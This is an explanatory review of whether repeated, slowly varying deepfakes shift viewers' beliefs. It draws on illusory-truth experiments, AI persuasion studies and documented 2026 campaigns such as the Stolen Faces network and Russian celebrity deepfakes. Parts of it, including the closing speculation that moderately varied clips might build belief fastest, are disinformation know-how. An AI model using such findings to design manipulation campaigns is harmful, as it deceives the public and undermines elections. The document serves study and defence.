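# Repeated Deepfakes and Gradual Belief Change: The Evidence and How to Study It

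## What is gradual belief change through repeated deepfakes?

Gradual belief change through repeated deepfakes is the hypothesis that a long series of synthetic videos, recordings and images, each slightly different from the last, can change what viewers believe, and that the change can last after the series ends. Psychologists have studied persuasion systematically since the 1940s, and researchers have studied deepfakes since the word appeared in 2017. But no published experiment appears to have shown people deepfakes that change in small steps over several weeks and then measured their beliefs. Arguments for and against the hypothesis therefore rely on studies of narrower questions, such as how a single fake video affects viewers or how long the effect of a single persuasive message lasts.

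### An example and its vocabulary

Suppose that Ana lives in a town where the deputy mayor, Cole, oversees building contracts. About once a week for three months she comes across a short clip of Cole. In an early one he seems to grumble about the town's auditors. Some weeks later he seems to joke that the same firm always wins. In the last he seems to tell a colleague that he steers contracts to a friend. Cole said none of this. (He and Ana are both fictional.)

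A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) traces the word to a Reddit user who posted fabricated intimate videos in November 2017. People use the word loosely. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan sorted 826 academic papers with the help of a language model and found that 167 discussed deepfakes without clearly defining them. Of the other 659, 94.7% described a deceptive purpose and only 16.7% mentioned any other purpose.

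Under EU law, content can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. In its guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) sets four conditions: the content must resemble something, that something must exist or plausibly could, it must be a person, object, place, entity or event, and the result must falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone. A generated video of a politician-like figure giving a speech qualifies, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. This definition is broader than Ana's case requires, since it covers fake places and products as well as people. It does matter for her case that the test depends on the audience the maker could foresee, including children and people who know little about AI, because the same clip can then count as a deepfake for one audience and not for another.

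An exposure is one occasion on which a person sees or hears a message, so watching the same clip twice counts as two exposures. A view count is the same whether a thousand people each saw one clip or a hundred people each saw ten, but the hypothesis is about people who are exposed repeatedly, like those in the second group.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, define a belief as a statement about whether a proposition is true, and distinguish it from an attitude, which includes how a person feels. Ana can believe or disbelieve the claim that Cole steers contracts to a friend, while her liking for him is an attitude. The two often go together, but Ana might come to dislike Cole without accepting any accusation against him, or conclude that he is corrupt and still like him because he got the school roof fixed. A survey that records only his popularity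 would not show whether people believe the accusations.

Credibility is narrower, meaning how real or believable a viewer judges a particular item to be. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) treats this judgement as depending on interface cues as much as on content, so the account name or caption around a clip may matter as much as the face in it. Ana can decide that one clip is fake and still suspect Cole. Familiarity could contribute to this, because people tend to rate a repeated statement as truer than a comparable new one (the illusory truth effect).

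Finally, belief drift is a gradual shift in belief that happens over many exposures and that the person may not notice. At the start of the three months, Ana would have called the accusation "probably false". At the end she leans towards "probably true", and she could not name a day when she changed her mind.

### Five claims in one

For that story to be true, five things have to hold:

1. The clips reach the same person repeatedly.
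2. That person takes them in.
3. Each clip moves belief a little.
4. The movements add up.
5. The result lasts.

Any of these can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Ana's feed might show her only two of the twelve clips. She might see all twelve with the sound off, or take them for parody. She might watch attentively and understand every word without changing her mind. Or she might come to suspect Cole in the twelfth week but no longer suspect him by the twentieth.

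Adding up is the least obvious of the five. Suppose Ana rates the accusation on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true), and the first clip raises her rating by 0.1 points. If every clip does the same and nothing fades, twelve clips raise it by 1.2 points, enough to move her from "probably false" to just past the midpoint. If each clip instead has half the effect of the one before, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2 points. Ana's ratings right after each clip would be exactly the same if every clip added a full 0.1 points but she lost half of her accumulated shift before the next one. The difference becomes clear when the clips stop, because her rating stays where it is if the clips' effects were shrinking but returns to its starting point if she was forgetting. Researchers who ran only a single survey in the last week therefore could not distinguish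 a small lasting change from a small temporary one.

Psychologists have long broken persuasion into stages of this kind. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises William McGuire's twelve, which run from exposure and attention through comprehension and yielding to memory, decision and action. Each stage depends on success at all the earlier ones, so the whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of holding, given that the previous ones held, all five would hold about one time in three.

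In a simpler scheme with two steps, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) applied this scheme to political chatbots in two survey experiments with 10,417 participants. Once people were talking to the chatbots, the chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. The paper still concluded that the threat to democracies was unlikely to be substantial at the time, because it was hard to get voters into such conversations at scale, but it predicted that the risk would grow with chatbot use. The evidence is strong on the third claim and weak on the first, so a result about persuasive power cannot answer the question by itself.

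### How to tell whether a message moved anyone

Comparing people who saw the clips with people who did not would be misleading, because residents who already distrust Cole are probably more likely to follow the accounts that post them. Researchers avoid this problem with random assignment, letting chance decide who sees the clips and who sees something unrelated. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including their prior opinion of Cole, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the clips. The result is a difference between group averages. It does not show how the clips affected Ana in particular, because nobody can observe what she would have believed without seeing them.

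To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide that difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.2, an effect of 0.2 SD is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 points, for example an average of 2.74 among people who saw the clips and 2.50 among those who did not. The average viewer would then be at about the 58th percentile of the group that did not see the clips. Because answers are whole numbers, no one person can move 0.24 points, but the average would rise by that much if 24 of every 100 people moved up one step and the rest did not move.

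Wolfe and Williams measured belief change in 128 students who, in a survey at the start of the semester, had firmly believed or firmly disbelieved that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a randomly assigned text of about 1,900 words arguing for one side. On a nine-point scale where low numbers mean holding firmly to the original view, students who read the opposing text went from 2.23 to 4.02, while those who read a text supporting their view went from 2.06 to 2.48. After reading, the groups differed by 1.54 points, or roughly 0.9 SD.

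That is a large effect, partly because of the topic the researchers chose. Undergraduates knew little of the research on it, and few had children of their own. People in the second group also moved towards the middle, although their text agreed with them. Researchers should expect some movement like this whenever they select people for extreme answers, because a few of those people will have answered more extremely than usual that day. Without the comparison group, the researchers could easily have attributed the full 1.79 points to the opposing text.

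### Why people worry

Generative AI lets a propagandist produce many versions of a clip for little more than the price of one, and investigators have already documented influence campaigns that use synthetic media. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact produced with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and drew tens of millions of views. Using a harm-risk model, the analysts judged that 46 of them had substantive potential to contribute to specific harms, either directly or through the cumulative effect of repeated exposure to the same or similar claims. Neither this assessment nor the view counts show whether the same people saw the material repeatedly or whether it changed anyone's mind.

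The other reason is that a slow change may go unnoticed. Wolfe and Williams provide more direct evidence for this. After reading, their students tried to recall the answer they had given at the start of the semester. Those who had read the opposing text had moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02, but they remembered starting at 3.58. They therefore remembered a change of 0.44 points when the actual change was 1.79. A second experiment with 117 students gave nearly the same result, with an actual change of 1.74 points and a remembered change of 0.44. People probably rebuild an old belief from their present one, assuming they have not changed much, more than they retrieve it.

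By that logic, if someone asked Ana in the third month, she might well say that she had always had doubts about Cole. But participants in the experiment read one long argument in one sitting, and the instructions told them that the text presented one side. The experiment shows that people can miss a sudden change in their own beliefs. It did not test whether they miss a slow one more easily, though that is a reasonable guess.

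### Drift in conversation with AI

The closest thing to a theory of belief drift comes from work on chatbots. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as "a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition" towards a state that would not normally arise by itself. It distinguishes two kinds. Cognitive drift covers changes in a person's beliefs, in how much evidence they want before accepting something, and in which interpretations they still consider. Behavioural drift covers changes in what they do, as when someone who began by exploring arguments with a chatbot ends up posting its political claims without checking them.

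The paper is about repeated conversation, which limits how much of it carries over to deepfakes. In its account, a user's existing beliefs shape their questions, the chatbot tailors its answers to the user, and those answers shape the next questions, until the range of inquiry narrows and confidence rises without new information. Ana's clips do not answer her, so any drift in her case would have to come from the content and its repetition. The paper is also a framework with a research agenda, offering conjectures for others to test and no experiment of its own.

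Two of its points do apply to Ana. First, drift has to be measured against a baseline, so researchers need to measure people before it starts and again as it continues. Second, drift is not harmful in itself, since people also learn through gradual change from repeated contact with a subject. Ana's slow change of mind is a problem because the recordings of Cole are fake. If they had been genuine, she would have been finding out about a corrupt official.

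### The evidence of manipulation so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of AI's influence on belief, and experts nominated by over 30 countries helped guide it. It describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts this with rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument that the person can endorse. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, but Ana's case is clearly manipulation because fabricated recordings are not honest argument on any account.

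In laboratory settings the review finds that AI systems change people's stated beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do:

| Subject | Participants | Shift with AI | Shift with human-made messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 16.5 points (a reduction) | no comparison |

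The points are percentage points, but the studies measured them differently, so the rows are not a ranking. All four studies used written text or conversation, and none tested a series of fake videos. They are evidence on whether a message can change beliefs. The conspiracy study, whose effect was still there two months later, is also evidence on whether a change can last.

The review reports that people often spot deepfakes no better than chance, and that in one study listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Deepfakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to spot than text or audio alone, which would help Ana a little if Cole's clips include video.

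Outside the laboratory, however, Bengio and colleagues find limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it works better than human-made manipulation. Investigations by AI companies into influence operations found little sign that people had shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. The review suggests several reasons why manipulation may be harder in the real world. Distributing content often costs more than making it, which can limit its reach. People also have more to lose by being wrong about things that matter to them, and they hear competing views. Between clips, for example, Ana might read the local paper's account of the contracts.

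The evidence is thin, but that does not mean the effect is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ethical concerns make manipulation difficult to study under realistic conditions. For example, no university would let a researcher spend three months persuading a real town that its deputy mayor is corrupt.

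## Are such campaigns being run?

In the second half of 2026, networks of fake accounts targeted people in Canada and the United States with series of political deepfakes. Researchers documented two of these campaigns well enough to compare them with Ana's case. Both repeated their themes, as the clips of Cole did, but neither seems to have led viewers from mild claims to stronger ones. Nobody has measured whether either campaign changed viewers' beliefs.

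### The Stolen Faces network

In June 2026, Ashley Hetherington, an American content creator, posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October, she seemed to appear on an Instagram account called Raven, talking about Canadian job losses, American tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Whoever ran Raven had taken the first 21 seconds of her video, added an AI voice, altered her lip movements to match, and looped the result forwards and backwards for 200 seconds.

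*Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026), an incident report for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, places Raven in a network of at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, these accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays, 82% of them on TikTok. Over that period, the network grew from three active accounts posting two videos a day in total to 157 accounts posting 108 a day.

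The researchers traced the network by searching both platforms for the same format, titles, captions and typos. Shared typos are good evidence because strangers rarely make the same spelling mistakes, even though they may well pick the same topic. To show that a face was stolen, the researchers compared the fake with the creator's original. In Raven's reel, the pixel values around the hair and eyes closely matched Hetherington's (median correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, where 1 is identical), while those around the mouth did not (0.61). This test does not depend on anyone judging whether a clip looks fake, but it works only when somebody can find the original. The totals are probably too low, since the network was still growing when the researchers stopped collecting data.

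Most of the videos (84%) were about Canada, and the trade war with the United States accounted for 71% of views. The most-viewed story, a fabricated "48-hour ultimatum" from President Trump, drew 5.1 million views, nearly a quarter of the network's total. The campaign overlapped with Quebec's and British Columbia's elections, Alberta's referendum and the US midterms.

The researchers could not establish who ran the network. Its accounts registered and posted at hours that do not suit anyone living in North America, and they go quiet when it is night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts also have Chinese-language settings or list China as their place of registration. Steel concludes that the operators were almost certainly outside North America and treats the Chinese traces as the only clue to which country they were in. Even a confirmed location would not show who was behind the network,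 because people in one country can work for a client in another.

The purpose of Stolen Faces is also unknown. Such networks are often run for money. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) described a foreign-run set of Facebook pages that earned advertising income from AI-generated fake news. Of the 5,894 posts examined on pages aimed at Canadians, 54% were false or unsupported. Stolen Faces had no visible way of making money, which makes a political motive more likely, but its operators could have been building an audience to profit from later.

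None of the videos disclosed the use of AI, and TikTok's own label appeared on only 4% of those built on real creators' footage. All the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before the researchers published. On 13 November, TikTok announced that it had removed accounts associated with the network (CTV News, *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods*, 2026). A week later, three months after the campaign began, it made a deepfake-detection tool for public figures available worldwide (AFP, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026).

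### What 22.1 million plays leave open

The network posted often enough for repeated exposure. In its last days, the average active account posted about five videos a week. Someone who watched every video from one account would have seen twelve clips, the number made of Cole, in under three weeks.

Few people followed the accounts, however. Most of the network's TikTok followers were Canadian or American, and those followers numbered about 30,500. The network's TikTok videos were played about 18 million times, or nearly 600 times for each of those followers. Even if the true following was twice as large, followers can hardly have produced most of the plays, so TikTok's recommendations probably did. Recommendation systems tend to show people more of what they have already watched, so some viewers plausibly saw the clips repeatedly, but play counts don't measure how many. If two million people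 saw one clip each and 200,000 saw a hundred each, the total would be 22 million plays, close to the real one, but belief drift could happen only in the smaller group.

Some plays may not have come from people. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tests how well platforms resist commercial sellers of fake engagement. In its tests, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms that Stolen Faces used, removed only a small share of the fake accounts. This is not evidence that the network bought plays, but it is a reason not to treat a play count as a count of people.

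The only evidence for or against the second of the five claims, that people take the clips in, is anecdotal. Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, interviewed Cole Bennett, an Alberta political commentator (unrelated to the fictional deputy mayor). Bennett learned in October that fakes were using his face when his followers began sending him the videos. People who know a creator's voice and opinions can spot a fake more easily. A Canadian who had never heard of Hetherington would have had nothing to compare Raven's version with.

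The most useful evidence on whether the clips could add up is a set of six reels that one Instagram account posted between 23 and 30 October. All six used the same clip of the creator Andrei Jikh with different scripts. In one, Jikh seems to announce that Canada's economy is collapsing. In another, he seems to describe a Canada that is building a future beyond the United States. The account repeated the format, but the reels do not build step by step towards one belief. If the first reel moved a viewer 0.1 points towards pessimism about the economy and the other moved them 0.1 points back, the net change would be zero, however many times the account repeated the pair. A viewer who saw both might also notice the contradiction and stop trusting the account.

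Viewers could still gradually form a more general belief. Both scripts treat the relationship with the United States as a central problem for Canada, and a person who saw dozens of videos on that theme might come to think the conflict more serious than they otherwise would, without accepting any one claim. This is a guess that the researchers did not test. They did conclude that the operators were willing to spread falsehoods that set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other. That conclusion is about the content and does not show whether Canadians became more divided.

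### The celebrity clips before the US midterms

On 11 and 12 September 2026, less than two months before the US midterm elections, at least eight posts appeared on X with two videos each. In the videos, Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd, Sarah Jessica Parker and other well-known Americans seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The commentator Lautman explains in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (2026) that the makers used real footage, manipulated the audio and added CNN's logo.

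In most of the clips, the celebrity says they can no longer vote for the Democrats after learning something disturbing about them, and asks viewers to share the video. The supposed offences included corruption, exploiting children and supporting "the Zelensky regime". Some clips attacked individual candidates, such as Roy Cooper, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina.

These details come from The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, received the material from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. The Insider also obtained links to the original posts but did not publish them, to avoid spreading the videos further. Antibot4Navalny attributed the clips to a Russian operation it calls Matryoshka, after the nesting doll, because the operation's accounts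 hide behind one another. It based the attribution on the accounts that posted the clips, which belonged to the Matryoshka network. The attribution is therefore more direct evidence of who distributed the clips than of who made them, and it depends on how accurately Antibot4Navalny had identified the accounts earlier.

American officials later gave it some general support. On 21 October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, told reporters about a classified briefing on a Russian misinformation campaign against Democratic candidates. Landay (2026) reports that they could not give details, in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. Warner mentioned AI-made advertisements against two Senate candidates, James Talarico in Texas and Jon Ossoff in Georgia, but he was citing news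 reports. Matishak (2026) reports that Warner and Himes hedged on how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been, in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*.

According to the headline of Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026), US intelligence blames Russia for the celebrity clips. Neither Landay's nor Matishak's account is that specific. The Russian embassy did not respond to Reuters, and Moscow has previously denied meddling in US elections. Russia is likely responsible, but almost all the public evidence linking it to these particular videos comes from Antibot4Navalny.

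Posts from Russian bots on X show tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg's reporters found that fake engagement inflates the counts, according to Meduza's summary of their findings. A clip can gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, and the posts attract almost no likes or reposts. Real viewers would normally keep arriving for longer and leave some reactions, so the number of people who saw a celebrity clip on X may be a small fraction of the displayed figure.

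A separate set of deepfakes may have reached more people. On 20 October, videos on X baselessly accused Talarico of sexual assault, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers from Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University attributed the videos to Storm-1516, another Russian operation, which they linked to Russian military intelligence. The only evidence of reach is again a view count, and a single popular post is a poor example of a long campaign.

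The celebrity clips had a more consistent message than Stolen Faces but less exposure. They showed many celebrities making the same accusation in slightly different words, so a person who saw several clips would have heard one message repeated. But if bots produced most of the views, few people saw several.

The content was not gradual either. In Cole's first clip he only grumbles about auditors, whereas the celebrities called Democrats criminals and paedophiles from the beginning and ended by telling people how to vote. Himes's description of the Russian effort as "throwing everything out there" also sounds unlike a patient sequence. It fits better with an attempt to make voters distrust elections in general, which would not require consistent messages.

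### Repetition without an organiser

People can also see a deepfake repeatedly without anyone planning it. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) follows one fake video of Mark Carney. After the original disappeared from TikTok, four posts with different versions were still up. Users posted the video repeatedly on X a few days after Canada's 2025 election, and it also reached Facebook and Instagram.

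Someone with accounts on several of these platforms could have seen the fake Carney video more than once, in slightly different cuts. The differences came from copying and did not shift the message in any consistent direction, since each version carried part of the same message. For the first claim, this repeated exposure matters more than the number of accounts behind the video. Taking down an original does not end exposure, and a campaign's organisers may control only some of the repetition.

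### What AI changes, and what nobody has measured

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations, argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The examples are not limited to fake faces. Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to mass-produce articles.

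Stolen Faces clearly added quantity. Its daily output grew more than fiftyfold in three months, and one account made the same person appear to deliver six scripts in eight days. Quality is harder to judge. The network redrew lips well enough that TikTok's label rarely appeared, but it looped 21 seconds of footage for over three minutes, and its narrators contradicted themselves.

No documented campaign looks like Ana's. A slowly changing series needs many versions of a clip, but judging by the six scripts, the cost of making them is no longer much of an obstacle. Operators may not have thought of working gradually, or may not think it worthwhile. Investigators may also have missed such campaigns. Researchers found these two networks through copied captions and bot accounts they already knew, so the cases on record are probably cruder than the average campaign.

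Even if every play were human, the play count would not measure the clips' effect on viewers. If a survey had found Canadians more hostile to the United States in November than in August, real news could explain the whole change, because the two governments were in tense trade talks throughout. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would mislead here as it would in Ana's town, since TikTok probably recommends trade-war clips mostly to people who already care about the trade war. Researchers learned more about Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter by matching survey answers to what had appeared in respondents' feeds. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes.

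TikTok and Instagram could settle the first claim for Stolen Faces from their own records, which should show how many clips each account holder watched and for how long. To test the third, fourth and fifth claims, researchers would also need to know what those viewers believed before August and what they still believed after the videos were gone.

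## Why do repeated claims come to seem true?

Nobody has studied the viewers of Stolen Faces, but psychologists have been measuring the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer even though people have learned nothing new about it, for almost fifty years. These experiments are the best evidence for the third of the five claims, that each exposure changes belief a little, and they also bear on whether the changes add up and last. Nearly all of them used written or spoken sentences, so they don't show whether repeated images and video have the same effect.

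### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran the first experiment in 1977. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023) describes how participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", though it is a rodent). In the later sessions, half of the statements were repeated and half were new. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that ratings of the repeated statements rose from each session to the next, as much for false statements as for true ones.

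Most later experiments have an exposure phase and a test phase. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) reported a typical one in *The Trajectory of Truth*. In the exposure phase, participants read 64 trivia statements and sorted them into topics such as geography or sport. In the test phase, they saw 16 of those statements mixed with 16 new ones and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The size of the effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones.

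The researchers took two precautions to make that difference meaningful. They first tested 240 statements on other people and kept the 128 that those people were least sure about, such as "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years" (it takes over 200 million). They also rotated the statements, so that statements that were old for some people were new for others. Otherwise, the old statements might have seemed truer because they happened to be more plausible. This works like random assignment, except that chance decides which statements a person sees twice instead of which people see the clips.

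### Two explanations, and what happens when the wording changes

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a message. A statement is easier to read the second time, and readers mistake that ease for a sign that the statement is true. Other sources of ease can have the same effect. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in an easy-to-read font or in speech that was easy to understand. The effect reversed when researchers taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, which suggests that people interpret the feeling according to what they have learned.

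Treating repetition as a clue to truth is usually sensible, because most events have one true account and many possible false ones, so the true one tends to come up more often. The clue misleads people only when someone repeats a false claim. In Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020), the psychologist Lisa Fazio explains that children as young as five already use it.

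A newer explanation, Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, starts from what is already in a person's memory. Riesthuis and Woods illustrate it with the statement "The pan-American highway is the longest road in the world". Most readers already connect "highway" with "road", but they may never have connected this highway with "longest". Reading the sentence creates or strengthens that link. At the second reading the parts fit together better, so the sentence is easier to process and seems truer. The two explanations are compatible, since the referential theory mostly explains why a repeated statement is easier to process.

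They can come apart when the wording changes. Suppose Ana first reads "Cole steers contracts to a friend" and later one of these:

- "The deputy mayor sends building work to someone he is close to." The meaning is the same but almost every word is different. If ease came only from having seen the same words before, this sentence would gain little. If it came from the meaning, or from links between ideas in memory, the sentence would gain about as much as an exact repeat.
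- "Cole stopped contracts going to a friend." Most of the words are the same but the meaning is the opposite. An explanation based only on familiar words predicts a gain here too. The referential theory predicts none, because the old links do not fit the new sentence.

Fluency researchers usually count how easily people process a statement's meaning as well as its words, so both camps can accept that paraphrases raise belief. Contradictory statements are a better test between the two. The psychologists Udry and Barber argue that repetition raises belief only if the statements agree in meaning. If they are right, the contradictory Andrei Jikh reels in Stolen Faces would have gained little credibility from showing the same face six times.

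Ana's clips fit neither case exactly. In the early ones, Cole only complains about auditors and jokes about a firm that always wins, so they do not repeat the accusation in other words. Under the referential theory, they might still make the accusation easier to take in by linking Cole, the auditors and the contracts in Ana's memory before anyone accuses him. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but the standard experiment does not test it, because its test statement always has the same meaning as the original.

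### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published from 1977 to 2025. They estimated an average effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) in Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.2, that is about 0.44 points.

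That figure already includes a correction for small-study effects. Small studies produce noisy results, so if journals publish mainly the impressive ones, the published small studies will overstate the effect. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the illusory truth effect reported a statistically significant result, which is suspiciously high. Ye and colleagues found that the least precise studies reported the largest effects, as expected, and adjusted the average downwards. The adjustment is less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

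The average hides large differences between kinds of study:

| Kind of study | Effect (g) | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Participants first read or listened passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Participants first did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Participants first judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
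| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Repeated in other words (gist) | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| No cue to truth or falsehood | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

The rows are simple averages, so the differences between them may partly come from other differences between the studies. When Ye and colleagues held the other features constant, the differences for headlines, judging truth first and cues of falsehood remained, but the difference between gist and exact repetition did not. The higher average for gist rests on only 16 of the 366 estimates and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that a claim loses its advantage when reworded. The gist row is probably the most relevant to a campaign that keeps varying its clips, though it is also among the rows with the fewest estimates.

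Ana's clips look more like headlines than trivia, so 0.17 SD, or about 0.2 points on the same five-point scale, may be a better guide to her case than 0.37 SD. Researchers choose trivia because nobody knows the answer, but many headline studies used real and fake news without first checking that it was ambiguous, and people can often tell real news from fake. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more careful.

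The pooled estimate describes the effect of a single earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement several times before the test. They judged 139 of the 182 studies to raise some concern about bias, mostly because the researchers had not published their plans in advance, but the effects in those studies did not differ reliably from the effects in the others. Almost all the research comes from Europe and North America.

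### Why the first encounter matters

Repeating a statement affects people much less if they judged whether it was true when they first saw it. One explanation is that judging it makes them recall what they know, so they later rely less on how easy the statement feels. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found this reduction for news headlines. They also compared two earlier studies and noticed that the effect of repetition was larger when participants had first rated how funny a headline was than when they had rated their willingness to share it, perhaps because deciding whether to share something involves some thought about whether it is true.

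Scrolling through a feed is closer to the passive conditions, since no one asks Ana to rate each clip for accuracy. She may judge a clip's accuracy anyway if it surprises her, but the protection this gives may be brief. Ye and colleagues cite research in which it disappeared after about two days, and Ana's clips arrive a week apart.

On average, participants who were given a cue during the exposure phase that a statement was false later rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The type of cue seems to matter. Telling people afterwards which statements were false gave an effect of −1.12 (7 results), and telling them that a source was unreliable gave −0.73 (16 results). Labelling statements as false gave 0.04 (5 results), which is indistinguishable from zero. With so few results, this ranking is tentative. General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no reliable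 difference.

### How many repetitions it takes

Hassan and Barber measured how belief grows with the number of exposures. In their first experiment, 51 people saw trivia statements one, three, five, seven or nine times each, for four seconds at a time, in a session of about an hour. In the second, 57 people saw statements up to 27 times. A week later they rated the old statements and new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

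| Times shown | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing raised the rating by 0.62 points and the other 26 showings together raised it by another 0.61. After nine showings, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Hassan and Barber conclude that belief grows with the logarithm of the number of showings, so each doubling, such as from one showing to two or from eight to sixteen, adds roughly the same amount.

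If the effect of repetition follows a logarithmic curve that starts at 0.1 points, twelve clips raise Ana's rating by about 0.37 points. That is less than the 1.2 points they would add if every clip had the same effect, but more than the 0.2-point maximum if each clip had half the effect of the one before. The small increases do add up, but Ana gets most of the available gain in the first few weeks. A campaign that relied on repetition alone could not push her steadily from "probably false" to "probably true".

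Fazio, Pillai and Patel tested repetition in a setting closer to daily life than an hour of trivia on a screen. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, they texted participants five trivia statements a day for 15 days and asked how interesting each one was. On day 16, 435 people rated ten key statements, which they had seen between one and 16 times, counting the final survey itself. Belief again rose logarithmically, by roughly 0.2 points on a six-point scale with each doubling of views, and was still rising at 16 views. False statements gained as much as true ones.

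Fazio and colleagues also varied the timing. Some statements arrived daily in the period just before the survey, while others arrived every second, fourth or eighth day. The two schedules produced about the same ratings. Spacing might not matter, or spaced repetition could have had a stronger effect that was offset because participants had seen the daily statements more recently, on average.

Each repetition raises truth ratings by less than the one before, and a simple model of memory built by Fazio and colleagues suggests why. In the model, each reading stores an imperfect copy of the statement, keeping about 60% of its features. When a person meets the statement again, it feels familiar to the extent that it resembles the stored copies, and a statement that feels more familiar than the others gets a higher truth rating. With those rules alone, every repetition adds about as much familiarity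 as the last, so the model did not reproduce the flattening curve. The model reproduced it once they added a rule that people store a statement less completely the more familiar it already is, perhaps because they stop paying attention.

If the added rule is right, viewers would store a varied clip better than an exact copy because it is partly new, but a clip that varied too much would no longer resemble the earlier ones. A series of clips with an intermediate amount of variation might therefore build belief faster than exact repetition. Nobody has tested this, and Fazio and colleagues stress that a good fit does not prove that the mind works as their model does.

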